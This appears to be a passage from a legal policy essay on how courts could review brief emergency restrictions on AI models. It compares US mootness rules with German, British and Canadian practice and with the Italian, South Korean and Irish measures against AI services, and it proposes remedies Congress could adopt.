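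West (2026), in *Taming the Shadow Docket*, collects similar complaints that the Supreme Court's justices often give no reasons for their emergency rulings, step in too early and change the law without full briefs. He doubts that better procedures inside the Court would fix this, because someone will always ask the justices to step in when a lower court blocks or allows an important policy. Here too, whoever lost on day 14 would ask a higher court for help within days, so the first ruling would rarely be final.

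Splitting the case reduces the danger. In the first two weeks, the judge would decide only whether the law allows an order of this kind. In June, that meant reading a statute, some regulations and three advisory opinions. Rozenshtein published a legal analysis of the order three days after Commerce issued it, so 14 days is short but not absurd. Harder questions, such as how serious the bypass was, would wait until day 45. A mistake on the legal question could still do lasting damage, especially if all cases went to one court. Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon's measures went to two courts, which disagreed about the government's motives. That disagreement would not have emerged if one court had heard both challenges.

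Judges may also know too little about AI to evaluate the evidence. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and Judge Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. The judges also asked how a fixed ruling could deal with a technology whose abilities and risks keep changing (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DoD at the D.C. Circuit*). If unpredictability alone justifies a restriction, a court would uphold nearly any order against a model, however quickly it ruled. Katsas's majority opinion in September came fairly close to accepting that reasoning when it held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

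The California case suggests that a judge needs informed parties on both sides more than technical training. The Pentagon dropped, within weeks, its claim about interference with installed models once Anthropic could answer it in court. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Federal rules already allow a judge to appoint an independent expert, but finding one with no ties to a leading AI developer might take longer than two weeks.

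### Secret evidence

Federal judges can read classified material without a security clearance, but the lawyers arguing before them usually need one, which can take months to get. ACUS proposed that Commerce let an exporter's lawyers see classified evidence, where this was safe, under a court order not to reveal it. If Commerce withheld any of it, the Secretary or a delegate would have to read the withheld evidence personally and certify that it supported the decision.

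Lawyers would need clearance beforehand to contest an 18-day order. Since 2015 the surveillance court has kept a standing list of cleared outsiders whom it can ask to argue against the government. Britain goes further with "special advocates", cleared lawyers who represent people accused on secret evidence. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally cannot discuss it with the client. That would be a serious handicap in a dispute about a bypass, because the developer's engineers would be best able to spot a mistake.

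Some developers could examine classified evidence. Before the Pentagon dispute, the Defense Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, so at least some of its staff could have done so. A small developer would probably have no cleared staff. Customers such as Legion would not either, but they would need secret evidence much less, because their best argument concerned the meaning of "export". Gorsuch was pleased that the Court had decided the TikTok case without the classified material the government had withheld from the company. A judge could often rule without such material on day 14.

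### Withdrawal on the day before the ruling

Commerce could still wait until 25 June and withdraw the order if it expected to lose. Under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, the case would then probably be dismissed as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed an appeal as moot after the Defense Department rescinded a policy on noncitizens in the military. The department had already lost in the trial court, but the judges saw no sign that it had rescinded the policy to avoid a ruling.

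The timetable would still have helped the customers, who would have got their models back five days earlier. By then, Commerce's reasons would have been public for 11 days, so companies would have known which legal theory the department relied on and how it answered the first objections.

Congress cannot make a federal court decide a dispute that has ended, although it could give the plaintiff a claim that outlasts the order. It can also limit the power it has delegated. For example, if Commerce withdrew an order or let it lapse before the court ruled, the law could bar the department from restricting any other model on the same legal theory until a judge approved that theory. In a real emergency, Commerce could ask a judge for provisional approval within hours, as investigators do when they need a search warrant at night.

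Officials could get around this by choosing a different statute or making an informal request, and lawyers would argue about what counts as the same theory. But Commerce could use an untested reading of "export" only once, for at most three weeks, and would then have to defend it before a judge. It could no longer use that reading against one developer after another, withdrawing each order before a court ruled.

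## Court rulings on orders that have already ended

Even in an expedited case, a US federal court normally dismisses the suit without a ruling if officials withdraw the order the day before the court would have ruled. Courts in Germany, Britain and Canada can sometimes rule anyway. Many US state courts can too, when a moot case raises an important public question, because the federal Constitution's limit on moot cases does not bind them. Legal systems can therefore choose whether to dismiss these cases, though Congress has less freedom to change the federal rule than foreign legislatures have to change theirs.

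### Germany's right to a declaration

Germany's constitution gives people access to a court whenever a public authority violates their rights. According to ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, this guarantee was a response to Nazi rule, which had largely suppressed access to the courts.

Someone who challenges an official decision normally asks the court to cancel it. If the authority withdraws the decision first, or it lapses, the claimant can ask for a declaration that it was unlawful. Under section 113(1), fourth sentence, of the *Code of Administrative Court Procedure*, the court must rule on that request if the claimant has a "justified interest" in the declaration. Courts apply the same rule by analogy to decisions that ended before anyone sued, so a claimant can sue over an 18-day order in the fourth week after it was issued.

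The claimant has to show the justified interest. The Federal Administrative Court restated the recognised kinds in a police case in April 2024, as the case note *Qualifizierter Grundrechtseingriff als Voraussetzung des Fortsetzungsfeststellungsinteresses* (2024) reports:

- **Repetition:** the authority may well take a similar decision in similar circumstances.
- **Rehabilitation:** the decision damaged the claimant's reputation, and the damage continues.
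- **Damages:** the claimant plans to sue for compensation and needs the ruling for that. This normally counts only if the decision ended after the claimant went to court, because otherwise the claimant can go straight to the civil courts.
- **Short-lived measures:** the decision is of a kind that typically ends before a court can rule, and it seriously infringed a fundamental right.

An American plaintiff with no claim for money has to show a reasonable expectation of facing the same action again, while a German plaintiff can succeed without showing any risk of repetition. American courts, however, do not ask how serious the infringement was.

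A pandemic case shows how much the German test depends on the seriousness of the infringement. In *Kein Fortsetzungsfeststellungsinteresse hinsichtlich versammlungsrechtlicher Beschränkung in Form einer Maskenpflicht bei einer Versammlung* (2024), Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) refused to rule on an expired duty to wear masks at a demonstration. It did not consider the duty a serious infringement. To establish a risk of repetition, the claimant would have had to show that another pandemic with a potentially deadly airborne virus and no vaccine was a real possibility in the foreseeable future. That standard is about as strict as the one American courts applied when they dismissed pandemic cases.

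Courts did rule on a harsher restriction in Bavaria, which in April 2020 let people leave home only for a good reason. That version of the restriction lasted 19 days, one day longer than the June order. In November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court upheld a judgment that it had been disproportionate because it stopped people even from sitting outdoors alone. The claimants had used a separate procedure for challenging regulations, but the court agreed to hear their case for similar reasons.

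Businesses can use these arguments too. In *Inzidentkontrolle eines Überlassungsverbots für Silvester-Feuerwerke im Rahmen des Infektionsschutzes* (2024), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht asked whether pandemic bans on supplying fireworks before New Year's Eve had seriously infringed the freedom to carry on an occupation.

Under these rules, Anthropic could have asked for a declaration in July 2026 because Lutnick had reserved the power to reimpose the controls. Officials had also publicly called the company reckless, which might have given it an interest in restoring its reputation. Legion would have had a weaker case, since the order did not mention its conduct and a judge might not have considered 18 days without one software tool a serious infringement. Legion had sued before the withdrawal, so it could have cited a planned claim for damages, but German courts disregard such a plan when the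 claim is obviously hopeless. Damages require that the official was at fault and owed the claimant a duty, and Commerce had dealt only with Anthropic.

### Discretion in Britain and Canada

No statute gives British courts a similar rule, but judges can choose to hear a case that no longer matters to the parties. The leading case is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Salem* (1999). The Home Office had stopped an asylum seeker's benefits after recording, without telling him, that it had refused his claim. He then received refugee status, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to hear his appeal.

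Lord Slynn wrote that judges should use this discretion cautiously and only for a good reason in the public interest. He gave the example of a separate question about what a statute means that does not depend on detailed facts and that many other cases will raise. Four years later, the House of Lords decided the question about unannounced refusals in another asylum seeker's case.

In *Dolan v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on one argument against lockdown rules that had already ended and refused to hear another. Simon Dolan, a businessman, and two other claimants challenged England's first lockdown regulations, which dated from 26 March 2020. The government had replaced them by early July. On 1 December the court agreed to decide whether the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 allowed a lockdown at all, since ministers were still using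 the same power, and held that it did. It refused to hear arguments about whether the old restrictions had gone too far, partly because they no longer existed.

A British judge could have split the June dispute in the same way, deciding whether remote use of a model is an export and leaving aside the evidence about the Amazon bypass. But customers who seek such a ruling risk losing, as the claimants did in *Dolan*, where the decision left ministers with clearer authority than before.

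Canada's test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Borowski v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1989). Joseph Borowski, an opponent of abortion, wanted the court to recognise the rights of the foetus, but before it heard him, its ruling in another case had struck down the provisions he was challenging. Under the test, a court first asks whether a live dispute remains. If none does, the court can still decide the case after considering whether the parties will argue it properly, whether a ruling justifies the court's time, and whether a ruling would intrude on the legislature's role. The court declined to decide Borowski's case, mainly because he was asking an abstract question that Parliament might want to address first.

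The justices accepted that a brief, recurring dispute can justify the court's time, but only if such disputes always end before a court can resolve them.

In February 2022 the Canadian government declared an emergency over the truckers' protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order and ended the emergency after nine days. Civil liberties groups and some protesters sued. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court considered the case moot but heard it anyway, because otherwise a government could avoid review by revoking an emergency before a judge could hear a challenge. In January 2024 he ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that parts of the measures violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026.

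This is the closest foreign parallel to what a challenger to the June order would have wanted. Two courts ruled on whether the emergency was lawful, even though it lasted half as long as the June order and the government had already ended it. The first ruling took 23 months. An AI model would probably be obsolete by then, but officials would still learn from the ruling what they could lawfully do to later models.

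The weakness of the British and Canadian approach is that a claimant cannot know in advance whether a judge will hear the case. Because that depends on how important the judge thinks the question is, a small company might reasonably decide not to pay for months of legal work.

### Three measures against AI services

Governments elsewhere have also restricted AI services for short periods. Three of the best-known cases ended without a court ruling on whether the restriction was lawful.

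| Measure | Time in force | How it ended | Ruling on legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | 29 days, from 30 March to 28 April 2023 | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions | None, then or later |
| South Korea's suspension of new DeepSeek downloads | 72 days, from 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek changed its privacy practices | None, then or later |
| Ireland's court action over X's training of Grok | 27 days under a temporary promise, from 8 August to 4 September 2024 | X made the promise permanent | None; the judge commented only on urgency |

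#### Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority's president signed the order alone as a matter of urgency, and the other members ratified it nine days later. The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected at the time, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency.

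OpenAI asked the Garante itself to lift the order. The Garante agreed to suspend it once OpenAI had taken seven steps, including a public notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). It reserved the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI did too little. OpenAI had 60 days to go to court, but the block lasted only about half that long. Fortune (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was back.

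A court later came close to reviewing part of this episode. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not running a public information campaign that the Garante had demanded in April 2023. OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds, including one about the campaign. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on the first ground, holding that the Garante had lost its power to decide in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU. The judge therefore did not consider the other nine grounds, and the block itself was not part of the case.

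*Establish, Then Escape*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that this reasoning may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did before it had a European base. The regulator's findings against the company, like the emergency order, therefore remain untested.

#### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended, but did not order, a temporary suspension of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after concluding that it would need considerable time to comply with privacy law (The Asia Business Daily, *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*). DeepSeek agreed. The measure was milder than Italy's because existing users could keep using the app and the web version stayed open (The Korea Times, 2025).

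DeepSeek could apparently decide when to return, and it returned after partially accepting the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

Nobody had an order to challenge. South Korean law lets people sue over some official decisions that have expired, but a recommendation does not usually count as a decision.

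The commission's conduct set a precedent, and the commission was evidently pleased with the result. In November 2025 it presented its findings, including the "voluntary suspension", in the final round of a government competition for the best examples of proactive administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

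#### Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has to apply to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 for an urgent suspension. It first used that power in August 2024, to stop X from training its Grok model on European users' public posts. On 8 August, X promised the court that it would suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August.

Justice Reynolds was satisfied that the application was urgent, because X had not introduced safeguards until months after the processing began and had not extended them to every user immediately. She did not decide whether the training was lawful. On 4 September X made its promise permanent and the court struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced.

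The Irish procedure resembles the proposal that Commerce should have to take its own emergency orders to court. A judge was involved from the start and the public could read her remarks, so the procedure was more open than the Italian or Korean one. But it produced no ruling, because the company gave the regulator what it wanted.

On the day the case ended, the commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models. The opinion, published in December 2024, gave developers a written standard to work from, but courts don't have to follow it.

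The German, British or Canadian rules would probably not have changed any of these outcomes, because they help only a claimant who still wants a ruling, and each company preferred to restore its service or end the dispute. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the Italian and Irish interventions led to real changes in AI products, but contrasts them with formal enforcement, which clarifies the rules for the rest of the market. A customer would have had more reason than the company to seek a ruling, but none is known to have sued.

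### What Congress could adopt

Congress could not simply copy the German rule, because federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff can still gain something from the judgment. But Congress could entitle plaintiffs to a remedy, such as a fixed payment for each day an unlawful order was in force.

Suppose ECRA entitled anyone who sued while an emergency order was in force to $1,000 for each day they lost access, if a court found the order unlawful. Legion could have claimed $18,000, even after Commerce withdrew the order. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that Congress cannot authorise damages for people who suffered no concrete harm, but Legion's claim should pass that test because losing a service the company relied on is a concrete harm.

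Federal law already contains something similar. Since 2001, victims of some kinds of deliberate illegal surveillance have been able to sue the United States and recover at least $10,000 each. Two other cases show how carefully Congress would have to write the new law:

- In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a claimant had to prove some actual loss before he could collect the $1,000 minimum in the Privacy Act. A law on AI orders should therefore state that nobody has to prove an amount.
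- In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Obama* (2012), a trial judge had awarded two lawyers $20,400 each for unlawful wiretapping. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award because Congress had not clearly agreed that the government itself would pay. The law should name the United States as the payer.

As with expedited review, the law would also have to let the judge interpret the export statute without deferring to Commerce.

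Commerce could try to avoid a ruling by paying Legion $18,000, which would be a cheap way to protect a useful legal theory. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a rejected settlement offer does not end a case, but it left open whether depositing the full amount would. The bar on reusing an untested theory after a withdrawal could also cover such payments.

A smaller reform would let plaintiffs recover their legal fees. Under a 2007 change to the Freedom of Information Act, a requester can recover fees if the agency releases records because of the lawsuit, even without a judgment. A similar rule for emergency orders would not prevent a case from becoming moot, but it would have made suing less expensive for Legion.

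Congress could also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for a legal opinion on an action that has ended. In January 2020, four months after the administration released military aid to Ukraine, the GAO concluded that the White House budget office had broken the law by withholding it. The budget office rejected that conclusion, and nobody could enforce it. A GAO opinion on the June order would carry less weight than a court judgment, but it would not require a plaintiff. Members of Congress could have cited one when they questioned Kessler in July.

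The main objection to fixed payments is that officials might hesitate in a real emergency. The risk seems small if the payment comes from the government's general fund for court judgments and no official is personally liable. But then the agency would hardly notice the cost, so the payments would do little to deter unlawful orders and would mainly serve to obtain a ruling.

Cost is a more practical problem. If 100,000 customers could each claim $18,000, one mistaken order would cost $1.8 billion. Limiting the payment to people who sued while the order was in force would avoid this, but it would favor people who could hire a lawyer within days. Congress could instead let any customer claim a single small sum, such as $500, and cap the total.

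Chief Justice Roberts's objection to plaintiffs who sue for a dollar also applies, because Legion would want the ruling more than the money. The payment is easier to defend than a dollar because it compensates for a real loss that is hard to measure. But judges would still be ruling on past emergencies with hindsight, and they could confirm the power that developers feared.

Officials could also avoid the payment by requesting an action instead of ordering it, as South Korea's regulator did with DeepSeek. Congress could extend the payment to requests backed by a threat, but customers would have as much trouble proving the threat as they would in a First Amendment suit.
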